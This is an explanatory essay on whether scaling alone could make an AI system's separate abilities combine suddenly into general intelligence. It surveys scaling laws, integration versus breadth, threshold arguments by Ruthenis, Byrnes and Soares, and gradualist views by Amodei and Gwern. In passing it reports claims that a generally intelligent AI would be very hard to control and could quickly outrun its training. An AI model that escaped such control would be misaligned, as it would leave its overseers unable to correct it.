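# Could AI Abilities Suddenly Combine into General Intelligence Through Scaling Alone?

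## The question and the terms it turns on

The wake-up hypothesis is the claim that scaling alone will at some point make an AI system's many separate abilities combine quickly into general intelligence. Scaling means training models with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while keeping the basic method the same. Some people who reject the hypothesis still expect scaling to produce general intelligence, but gradually. Others think that engineers have to design the integration, or that it requires a history of development. Some doubt that there is any single general intelligence to reach.

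Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) illustrates the idea. The authorities of a lunar colony install a computer, Mike, to calculate flight paths for pilotless freighters and run the catapult that launches them. This takes less than one percent of his time, so they keep adding hardware, including equipment to control other computers, more memory, more neural nets and a source of random numbers. By the third year, on the narrator's count, Mike has more than one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has neurons. He then "woke up," as the narrator puts it, although nobody had set out to build a mind.

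The image appeared in fiction before Heinlein. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) as a classic instance. In the story, people link all the computers in the universe and get alarmingly more than the sum of the parts. Vinge (1993) later treated the idea seriously in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listing large computer networks that "wake up" among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, expected the event to surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting that "we were just tweaking some parameters".

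The hypothesis is about what a system can do and how its abilities work together. It does not depend on the system being conscious, although the word "waking" suggests consciousness.

### Language models, their training and the software around them

Most current arguments about scale concern large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one using those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, describes this loop in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*.

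A network starts as a mathematical function full of random numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to make the wanted outputs more likely. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer, programmers specify the learning procedure but never write facts into the model, such as "apples grow on trees".

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text or other data. LeCun put a typical training set in 2024 at about ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. Sometimes people supply the scores, but for computer code and mathematical proofs a program can often check the answer. Transformer's *Scaling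 works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 news article, credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but says that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.

After training, developers normally freeze the model's parameters. The model can still use information in its current text, but it retains none of it once that text is gone. This falls short of continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after training ends.

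The harness fills part of the gap. It is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. When a model spends an hour on a programming task, the harness runs the code the model writes, passes back the error messages, saves notes before the text grows too long, and calls the model again. None of this changes the model's parameters. The architecture, by contrast, is the fixed design of a system, meaning what parts it has, how they connect and what each can store or pass on. Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

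### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers track pretraining by a number called the loss. They take text that the model has not seen, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Better prediction means a lower loss. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data is plentiful the loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

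$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}.$$

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the study, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 10 percent for the right token. Doubling that model's size lowers the loss to about 2.19 and raises the probability to about 11 percent. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would require a model about nine thousand times larger.

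The formula cannot hold forever, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. Later versions usually include a minimum loss, as in the form given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), $L(C) = L_{\infty} + AC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ may stand for model size, data or computation and $L_{\infty}$ is the loss that remains however large $C$ becomes. Experiments in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still yielded approximate power laws for ordinary language models.

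A smooth power law in the loss is not by itself a sign that intelligence is growing. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small two-layer networks learned to predict random walks on a graph, and their loss also followed power laws, although neither the walks nor the graph contained power laws.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, so it can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a larger model goes from ordinary performance on those tokens to perfect prediction. The overall loss drops by 0.1 percent, which would be hard to notice beside the 5 percent drop that comes from doubling the model. CSET's explainer makes the same contrast with real tests. Text prediction improves smoothly, while scores on individual tasks improve less evenly, with three-digit addition as the standard example. Researchers call an ability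 emergent if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They disagree about how much of the abruptness comes from the scoring method. Either way, the scaling law for the loss is compatible with a sudden change in what a model can do but gives no particular reason to expect one.

### Breadth, integration and mutual constraint

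"General intelligence" covers both breadth and integration, and a system can have one without the other. Breadth means doing many different tasks well. Integration means that the system's abilities use one another's results and correct one another's errors.

A phone has modest breadth. It holds a map, a calendar and a mail program, but on many phones a traffic jam on the map changes nothing in the calendar. The parts depend closely on one another in the game-playing programs that LeCun discusses in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, though such a program may play only Go. One component proposes promising moves, another evaluates where they lead, and the outcome of the game is used to correct the evaluations.

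Testing systems on a wide range of tasks measures the breadth of their abilities. If systems that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, statisticians may find a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. This factor describes how scores vary from system to system, but it does not establish that the abilities within any one system interact.

Integration needs a different test, which is mutual constraint, meaning that a change in one ability or belief produces the fitting changes in others. Suppose a woman driving to a dinner hears on the radio that the bridge is closed. She picks another route, expects to arrive twenty minutes later, and gives the bridge as her excuse when she phones her host. She does not start to doubt the date of the dinner, because the closure has no bearing on it. A system that chose the new route but kept giving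 the old arrival time would have both abilities, finding routes and estimating arrival times, without the link between them. An observer can check for the link from outside by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. Integration comes in degrees, and a system might have it among its beliefs about roads but not between those beliefs and the excuses it gives.

The wake-up hypothesis is about integration. A model that added one skill after another until it could do everything would meet a definition of general intelligence based on breadth, even if its skills had not combined.

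### Three readings of "scale alone"

People who argue about whether scale alone is enough for general intelligence often mean different things by "scale alone". On the pretraining-only reading, developers need only do more pretraining. The any-training reading keeps the same kind of network but allows any further training, including reinforcement learning. The outside-software reading also allows a harness, which is software around the network.

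The choice of reading affects how results are interpreted. For example, a model might fail at long proofs after pretraining, manage some of them after reinforcement learning, and become reliable only when a harness stores the intermediate results. This would support the claim that scaling alone is enough if scaling includes outside software, but would count against it if scaling means only pretraining. Those who think that engineers must add missing parts could fairly reply that the stored results were such a part.

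People who comment publicly rarely make clear which reading they intend. LeCun is clearer than most. He calls a language model "pure" only if it generates text directly, not if it produces many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to general intelligence "with some innovation", and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly half, according to Transformer. It is hard to tell from this whether he would count a new training method as innovation or as more scaling.

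Kaplan and colleagues' finding that design matters little concerns the proportions of one architecture, the transformer. When they varied these proportions while holding the network's size roughly constant, a network 6 layers deep came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers. The result doesn't show what would happen if a new kind of part were added, such as a global workspace, which is a limited shared store that makes its contents available to many specialised processes at once.

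### A sudden arrival and a later acceleration

"Sudden" is also ambiguous. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two hypotheses that earlier writers had tended to conflate. "Sudden emergence" means that artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself arrives abruptly. "Explosive aftermath" means that capabilities increase very quickly after AGI arrives, perhaps because the new system helps to build its successors. "Hard takeoff" can refer to either hypothesis. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* distinguishes them as a discontinuity to AGI and a discontinuity from AGI.

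Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how general intelligence could arrive suddenly in the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In this scenario, which he called "brain in a box", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, only narrow systems of little consequence exist for some time. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as capable as a person along most dimensions. He contrasted this with a "smooth expansion", in which AI systems can perform a wider range of tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. In that case, the first system able to do everything a person can do would already outperform people at most tasks, and would have highly capable predecessors.

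The wake-up hypothesis is about whether AGI arrives suddenly, not how fast progress is afterward. AGI could arrive gradually and still set off a rapid acceleration, or arrive overnight and then improve slowly. The hypothesis is also more specific than Garfinkel's concept of sudden emergence, because it includes a cause (scale) and a process (separate abilities combining).

Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive in a single advance, and describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare in technology generally. By this measure, fast progress is continuous if the field was already moving that fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also treats a takeoff as continuous even if AI goes from very powerful to incredibly powerful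 in a short time, as long as there is no jump along the way.

### Two disputes that usually travel together

The usual debate is between people who expect a large enough model to suddenly become generally intelligent and people who expect slow progress through better designs. This debate mixes two questions, how quickly abilities will combine and what will cause them to combine. A person's answer to one doesn't determine their answer to the other. In the table, "scale alone" allows any kind of training, and "added architecture" means new parts or a new design.

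| | Scale alone | Added architecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Vinge: computer networks may "wake up" unexpectedly | Steven Byrnes: a different and much more powerful kind of AI arrives abruptly |
| **Gradual** | Dario Amodei: larger models improve smoothly and predictably | Yann LeCun: human-level AI comes step by step, through new designs |

None of the four fits perfectly. Vinge tied his forecast to hardware, but he also expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and the networks he described included their human users. He is in his cell more for the scenario he described than for any theory of scale. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, has since argued for a threshold in more detail. In *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, describes the sudden arrival of a new paradigm, which is different from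 a merger of abilities that language models already have.

Amodei, now head of Anthropic, co-wrote Kaplan and colleagues' paper, and the essayist Gwern Branwen shares his confidence in scale. The smooth curves in that paper describe loss, so the claim that scaling will produce general intelligence goes beyond them. Amodei's view also counts as "scaling alone" only if the term covers any kind of training, since the leading companies follow pretraining with reinforcement learning.

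In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann LeCun* (2024), LeCun says that AGI is "not going to be an event" and that scale is "necessary but not sufficient". Both he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus call for added structure. Byrnes could accept the claim about scale and still reject the claim that AGI won't be an event. LeCun also does not accept the word "general". He told Manyika that human intelligence is highly specialised and that no system can be completely general.

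The table doesn't cover the view that general systems may not matter much. Garfinkel attributes roughly that view to his colleague Eric Drexler, who argued that specialised systems often outperform general ones and may continue to do most of the work.

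## The case for a sudden threshold

Most abilities develop gradually, so anyone who expects general intelligence to appear all at once has to explain why it would be different. Thane Ruthenis offers an explanation in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that a system with it is far more capable than any without it and works differently inside. He also argues that such a system would be very hard to control, which is his larger point but a separate question.

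### An all-or-nothing property

Ruthenis begins with two analogies meant to show that an all-or-nothing ability is at least possible. One is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. A pocket calculator with only arithmetic keys lacks this ability, but would gain it if an engineer let it store results, choose its next step based on them, and repeat steps as often as necessary. Better machines can run faster or store more, but they can't do any new kind of computation.

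Ruthenis's other analogy is to probability theory, and it draws on the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes's textbook starts from a few requirements for sensible reasoning, such as that two valid routes to a conclusion should make it equally plausible. Degrees of belief that meet these requirements must follow the rules of probability. Ruthenis takes this as a sign that reality sometimes allows only one right way to do something.

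He then argues that human thought is universal in much the same way as a Turing-complete machine. People can model any mathematical object, and when a subject is too large to hold in mind, they bundle its parts into a new object. They treat a long run of chess moves as a strategy, for example, or a mass of traders as a market. They can then learn the rules that the new object follows. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, a person could in principle understand any of it. Some systems are too big for human memory, but Ruthenis considers this a quantitative limit, which pen and paper can ease.

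His last premise is that there is no other way to be general. An agent acts in a world far larger than its own mind, so it has to rely on summaries, and it can't know in advance what the next level of summary will look like. For example, knowing particle physics doesn't prepare anyone for geopolitics. An agent that could model only certain kinds of object would eventually get stuck. Any general system, including an artificial one, would therefore need the same open-ended ability that people have.

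In the discussion under the essay, Ruthenis illustrates the ability with a game. Someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe gets the rules again and an hour to think, then plays against a machine that moves at random. He expects the person to win easily. The person would see from the rules alone that the centre square is valuable, before playing even an imagined game. He describes general intelligence as a planner that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. That would be strong integration, because new knowledge would change every plan it bears on without any practice first.

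The probability analogy supports the argument less than it seems to. Jaynes's derivation establishes one correct set of rules, but a reasoner can follow them more or less closely. People, who are Ruthenis's model of general intelligence, often break them, for example by judging a detailed story more likely than a less detailed version of it. The case for a binary property therefore rests mostly on Turing-completeness.

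### A component that forms before its effects show

Ruthenis distinguishes a jump in a system's mechanism from a jump in what it can do. The component responsible for general intelligence forms first, and its effects may come later. He points out that humans with modern-sized brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they started civilisations.

He calls an AGI "weak" if it already has the component but gets little from it. The component may have very little computing power, or the system may rarely use it. Learned habits may override it, as instincts override people's decisions, and the rest of the system may still be bad at directing it. From outside, such a system would look almost the same as one without the component, and researchers who experimented on it would mostly learn about its older parts.

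This stage might last a while, or it might hardly exist. Ruthenis fears the latter because of what he calls an "agency overhang". Developers have trained language models on enormous amounts of data, but in his view they have not really trained them to pursue goals and perhaps don't know how. If the models do so well without general intelligence, their "instincts" must be far more advanced than any animal's. The first training method that rewards general intelligence even slightly would then apply to a system with far more computing power than the minimum general intelligence requires. The component could form and reach full strength within a few steps of a single training run.

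He compares the transition to grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and then, after further training, rather abruptly begins to solve examples it has not seen. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters in small steps, builds the machinery for this gradually, but the ability appears only once the machinery is complete, so test results alone would not reveal the build-up.

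The delay makes the claim hard to test. A model that performs badly may lack the component or have a weak one, and a model that performs well may be drawing on a huge stock of learned solutions instead. Ruthenis admits that nobody can reliably tell from the outside whether a model has the component, and he thinks the tools for looking inside are not yet good enough. Smooth progress therefore doesn't count against his claim, but models' past performance doesn't give it much support either.

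### Why scaling language models would not be enough

Ruthenis does not think scaling language models will reach his threshold. The wake-up hypothesis also requires that making the models larger would by itself produce the missing component, and he rejects that premise.

His reason is a guess about how the models work. Suppose a prompt gives a nonsense word the value −1 and asks for 3 plus that word. A model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. Ruthenis imagines that training has built a module for equations, with slots for names and values, and that the model merely fills the slots. He imagines more abstract modules above that one, up to something like "do mathematical reasoning", and similar hierarchies for philosophy or physics. The modules can be combined in so many ways that the model can handle nearly any prompt. But in his account only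 gradient descent can create new modules, and it stops when training stops. In psychologists' terms, the model has a great deal of crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skill) and no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something new).

He concedes that if the model can treat any string as a variable, and can imitate any style after learning a thousand, then enough modules would add up to full general intelligence "in the limit". But he objects that this might be a ruinously inefficient way to get there. Because this objection is about efficiency, it is less absolute than the claim that the property is binary, and cheaper computation or better training could weaken it.

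Ruthenis kept the same position in later posts. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he expected none of the known methods of improvement (pretraining, reinforcement learning and the software that turns models into agents) to reach AGI, so he rejected "scale alone" on all three of its readings. He expected somebody to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and thought it might be only "a slight tweak" to the architecture of language models. He wrote that, by default, everyone would die less than a year after that. In a footnote to *Research Agenda* (September 2025), he still called his main model "bearish" on language models, though he gave "nontrivial weight" to their progressing as fast as others expected. He added that if they did speed up towards superintelligence, he was not convinced it would happen predictably.

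In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis also says that language models solving mathematics might overturn his predictions. Their scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, have risen greatly since its release in late 2024. Ruthenis had described FrontierMath as "not that difficult" and mostly expected models to beat it, so higher scores alone do not show that models have solved mathematics, though they do make his view that models only fill slots harder to defend.

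Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for a sudden takeoff long before language models existed, seems to combine the same two beliefs. According to a reader's summary in the comments on *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky doubts current methods will scale to AGI but thinks the money flowing into the field might pay for finding a method that does. The views of the people who have argued hardest for a threshold therefore offer little support for the idea that scale alone will cross it.

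### How low the bar might be

One commenter on Ruthenis's essay drew the opposite conclusion from the Turing-completeness analogy. Very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits in a table with eight entries, yet it can in principle run any program. Ordinary computers passed this threshold decades ago, and people still had to write the useful programs one by one. If intelligence is similar, the recurrent neural networks of the mid-1990s may already have been general in the relevant sense, and progress since then has come from more memory, better algorithms and accumulated knowledge.

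Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a precondition, and that a mind also needs the planner from the tic-tac-toe example, which can act on any new concept the mind constructs. He added that a simple planner cannot be enough, or the hand-written symbolic programs of the last century would have succeeded. He thinks the planner is useful only when it has a rich model of the world and many learned habits to work with. He guesses that general intelligence forms when a system has acquired a critical mass of these and some part of it, perhaps the planner or the channel that carries information between habits, begins to act as a general-purpose machine.

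The commenter's answer was AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its surroundings and is as general as an agent could be. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and switching to approximations has not improved results nearly as much as other changes have. The commenter also thought that symbolic AI did work. It produced planning algorithms, proof assistants and computer algebra, each suited to its own kind of problem.

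Ruthenis's reply makes his position more plausible but weakens the case for a jump. If a general planner is useless without a rich model of the world, its value depends on how much the system knows, and knowledge comes in degrees. He could still be right that a system either has the planner or doesn't, but gaining it might make very little difference at the time.

A threshold can also depend on quantities that rise smoothly, as a standard result about random networks illustrates. Take a very large number of points and join pairs of them at random. Let $c$ be the average number of links per point. While $c$ is below 1, every connected cluster contains a negligible share of the points. Above 1, a single giant cluster appears, and its share $S$ of all the points satisfies

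$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

The giant cluster holds about 18 percent of the points at $c = 1.1$, 58 percent at 1.5 and 80 percent at 2. A giant cluster either exists or does not, even though the links arrive one at a time and the cluster grows from nothing.

If the points stand for abilities and the links for ways one ability can use another's results, this is about the best mechanism the wake-up hypothesis could have. Links accumulate for a long time with little effect, and then most of the abilities connect within a fairly narrow range of links per ability. But this is only an analogy, and abilities in a neural network have no reason to link up at random. The formula also gives no timescale, so going from one link per ability to two could take a month or ten years.

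### A new learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks crossing the threshold depends on how a system learns. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he argues that the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet found. As evidence, he notes that humans invented language, farming and science without examples to copy. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people wrote, so he regards them as a different and weaker kind of system.

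An AI system that imitates people is useful even when half-finished, because it picks up some of their knowledge. A system that has to work everything out for itself looks like a toy at that stage, so Byrnes expects such an algorithm to attract little attention or money until a small group gets the last pieces right. The change would then be sudden, with very little further research separating a system that seemed irrelevant from one that outperformed people. The system that outperformed people would not need much hardware.

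This gives a clearer reason for a jump than Ruthenis's analogies do, but it depends on there being a simple algorithm that large, well-funded laboratories have overlooked. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the sequence of events, arguing that if scaling stalled, the laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and progress would continue from where it had stopped. On this view, the new method would not come from a small group or be much of a surprise. If Byrnes is right, the wake-up hypothesis is wrong, because the jump would come from replacing the method that developers have been scaling.

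### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base their argument on a comparison of humans with chimpanzees. The ancestors of the two species separated some six million years ago, too short a time for many complicated new organs to evolve. Their brains have the same main parts, though the human brain has about three times the volume. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees have only simple tools. A small biological change evidently made a huge practical difference, and a small change in an AI system might do the same. Yudkowsky developed this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

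Soares compares AI training to evolution in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Evolution selected our ancestors for survival on the savannah, not for rocket engineering, yet the resulting brain could also handle orbital mechanics. He expects that at some point an AI system will likewise begin to generalise far beyond its training and quickly master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and Ruthenis identifies it with his own threshold.

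The usual objection is that human abilities came mostly from culture. The commenter who raised Rule 110 argued that language let people pool what they had learned and pass it on, and that knowledge then built up continuously. Chimpanzees can't learn a game from its rules because nobody can tell them the rules, so their failure is little evidence about how they plan. The long wait before civilisation, which Ruthenis uses to explain weak AGI, fits this account at least as well. People with the same kind of brain made stone tools for most of their history and spacecraft very recently, so much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an astronaut comes from outside the brain.

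Ruthenis thinks that culture and general intelligence need each other, because a mind without a general planner would have no use for concepts passed on by other minds. He would also expect that, if nothing like general intelligence existed, people would come across animals, perhaps octopuses, whose successful behaviour they could never understand. But people seem able to understand the animals they find. The commenter replied that nature did look incomprehensible at first and that people made sense of it over many generations, and neither persuaded the other. Ruthenis has a point that something let humans accumulate culture on a scale that chimpanzees did not. But if the important step was gaining access to accumulated culture, developers gave language models that access by training them on a large part of what people have written.

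Brain anatomy also counts against a special human component. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what one would expect of a primate brain enlarged to that size. This does not rule out small changes in wiring, but it is the best biological evidence for scale alone, since it suggests that more of an ordinary design was enough. It is much weaker evidence for suddenness. *Homo erectus* had a brain between a chimpanzee's and a modern human's in size, made better tools than chimpanzees do, and lasted well over a million years. The gap between chimpanzees and humans looks abrupt today partly because the species in between are extinct.

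Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised another objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting for skill at science or technology, so those abilities could remain poor for a long time and then improve quickly once selection favored them. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start and are likely to find the easy gains along the way. A jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans would then require something that developers had neglected. Byrnes and Ruthenis believe, roughly, that developers using current methods are neglecting something like this.

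### How often technologies jump

The history of other technologies gives a rough starting estimate of how likely a sudden jump is. In 2020, AI Impacts reported the results of a search for such jumps, measuring each by how many years of progress it equaled at the earlier rate. The researchers found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons equaled several thousand years of progress in explosive power per kilogram of material.

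About a third of the 38 trends the group examined contained a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is presumably lower. It separately reviewed the arguments for a jump at AGI and found none that raised the probability much above the low historical rate.

Some of the ten events came from a new principle, as nuclear weapons did, and these fit Byrnes's account. Others came from a decision to build something far bigger, such as the *Great Eastern*, an 1850s steamship much larger than any other ship of its time. These were jumps through scale, but they happened because the builders skipped the sizes in between, whereas AI developers have mostly trained models of each size before moving on to the next. The low historical rate of jumps can't rule out one in integration,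 which nobody has measured over a long period. But it does mean that a prediction of one must rest mostly on the specific arguments for it, and they are not strong enough to make a jump the default expectation.

### A practical threshold

Fewer of these objections hold against the weaker claim that a system whose ability grows steadily can still become useful for a whole class of work within a short period.

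Suppose a programming job takes an hour by hand. Giving it to an AI system takes 20 minutes of instructing and checking, and a failure adds two hours, one to undo the damage and one to do the job properly. If the system succeeds 60 percent of the time, delegating takes 68 minutes on average, which is slower than doing the job by hand. At 75 percent, the average is 50 minutes. The break-even point is a success rate of two thirds, so this improvement of 15 percentage points makes delegating worthwhile. If many people have similar jobs and lose similar amounts of time to failures, many of them will start delegating within the same few months.

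Something like this seems to have happened to programmers at the end of 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had improved only incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems became manageable. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement. Such a change requires no new component or merger of abilities, and it fits the AI Impacts findings because the underlying ability need not improve suddenly.

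In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) describes the same period and mentions giving up writing code by hand after almost four decades of programming. Fowler particularly credits Opus 4.5 used with Claude Code, the harness Anthropic built for it. The threshold programmers crossed may have depended on the harness as much as on the model.

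## The case for gradual integration through scale

The people most confident in scaling generally expect abilities to combine gradually, with no threshold, as training makes a network better at its task. Part of their confidence comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of research that general methods able to use more computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin.

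Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and this helps for a while. Progress then stalls, and a simpler method that relies on search or learning, with far more computation, does better. In 1997, a chess program using deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write down how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs containing hand-written knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

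Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so developers should build in only the methods that can discover them. If he is right, developers should presumably leave the links between abilities to learning too. But each of his examples involves a single ability, so they don't show that separate abilities will combine.

Sutton himself now doubts language models, according to Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him the year before speaking to the head of Anthropic in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Patel, who wasn't sure Sutton would put it this way, paraphrased the objection as saying that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use Excel. Sutton had already written in his essay that he wanted "agents that can discover like we can,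 not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

### Why prediction might reward sharing

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* made this case for language models after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once developers have an architecture they can apply uniformly, they need only train larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Gwern attributed a weaker form to DeepMind, in which researchers must first find the right algorithm for each part of a mind and can then scale each part.

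The argument starts with the order in which a network learns. A network that guesses text at random has a prediction loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences begin to make sense. People reach about 0.7. In the later stages, the remaining errors concern things like whether a character in a story is still alive. Always choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern therefore argues that the last small improvements require the most understanding.

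A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, so memorising is easier at first. But the training text contains far more sums than the network could store, so eventually the smallest mechanism that predicts them all is one that adds. Gwern allows that the switch from memorising to adding may be abrupt, a "phase transition" in a single skill.

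The same efficiency is possible across subjects. Suppose a model has to complete three passages. In one, a shopper spends 15 dollars and then 21 more. In another, a parcel posted on 15 March arrives 21 days later. In the third, a car moving at 15 metres per second speeds up by 21 metres per second. All three require adding 15 and 21 to get 36, though for the parcel the model must also subtract the 31 days of March to get 5 April. The model could learn addition separately for each subject, or learn it once and connect each subject to the same procedure.

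Let the procedure take up $A$ units of the network's capacity and each connection $c$ units, and let there be $k$ subjects. Separate procedures cost $kA$ and a shared one costs $A + kc$. If $c$ is less than $A$, sharing is cheaper when

$$k > \frac{A}{A-c}.$$

If $A = 200$ and $c = 50$, a separate procedure for one subject uses 200 units of capacity and a shareable one uses 250. For three subjects, separate procedures need 600 units and a shared one needs 350. For ten, the totals are 2,000 and 700. Training never computes these totals, but a network that wastes less capacity on duplicates has more left for reducing its other errors. Sharing also helps with rare subjects, because every shopping sum in the training text improves the procedure that the network uses for dates.

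A shared procedure is a modest kind of integration, since improving it helps with all three subjects. On this argument, the overall change would also be gradual, because each procedure becomes worth sharing at a different point in training or at a different model size. Thousands of small switches to shared procedures, some of them abrupt, could add up to a fairly smooth curve.

However, if connecting a subject to the shared procedure is as hard as learning the procedure again, sharing has no advantage. A larger network also has room for more duplicates, so adding parameters alone reduces the pressure to share, while more varied data increases it. Gwern suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many small ones, which favours simple solutions, but he presents this as one answer to a heavily debated question. He also cites agents that learned to play computer games. After training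 on hundreds of levels, they had learned those levels individually and did worse on others, but after thousands they began to handle levels they had never seen. This supports the point about variety, though levels of one game are much more alike than shopping and physics.

Before GPT-3, Gwern found the argument suspiciously like a magic trick. He thought a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but a real network might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's results changed his mind, and in a 2022 follow-up he wrote that "the curves have not bent".

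### More than pretraining

In the interview with Patel, Dario Amodei defended a version of this case that he first wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that what matters is computation, plenty of varied data, long training, numerical stability and an objective that remains useful as everything else grows, while clever techniques matter little. He recalled that GPT-1, trained mostly on fiction, did not generalise well to other text, while GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, did. When he gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, performing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it.

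Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. In his view, this gradual integration could be very fast. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws held for another year or two, they would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, by September he was also worried that AI systems were helping to build their successors and might speed up progress.

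Amodei's main doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Patel objected that people are good at both checkable and hard-to-check tasks, so if models do well only on the first kind, that suggests they don't really generalise. Amodei replied that models already showed substantial generalisation from checkable tasks to hard-to-check ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested some hard-to-check tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The generalisation Amodei described is evidently incomplete, though one round of tests can't establish whether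 the gap is closing.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that progress could stay on trend even if language models stall. He estimates the wait for a new approach with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a common form of the rule, if the last comparable advance came $a$ years ago, the chance that the next one is more than $t$ years away is $a/(a+t)$. The transformer is nine years old, which gives a one-in-four chance of an equally large advance within three years and an even chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, the chance reaches one in four after about five years.

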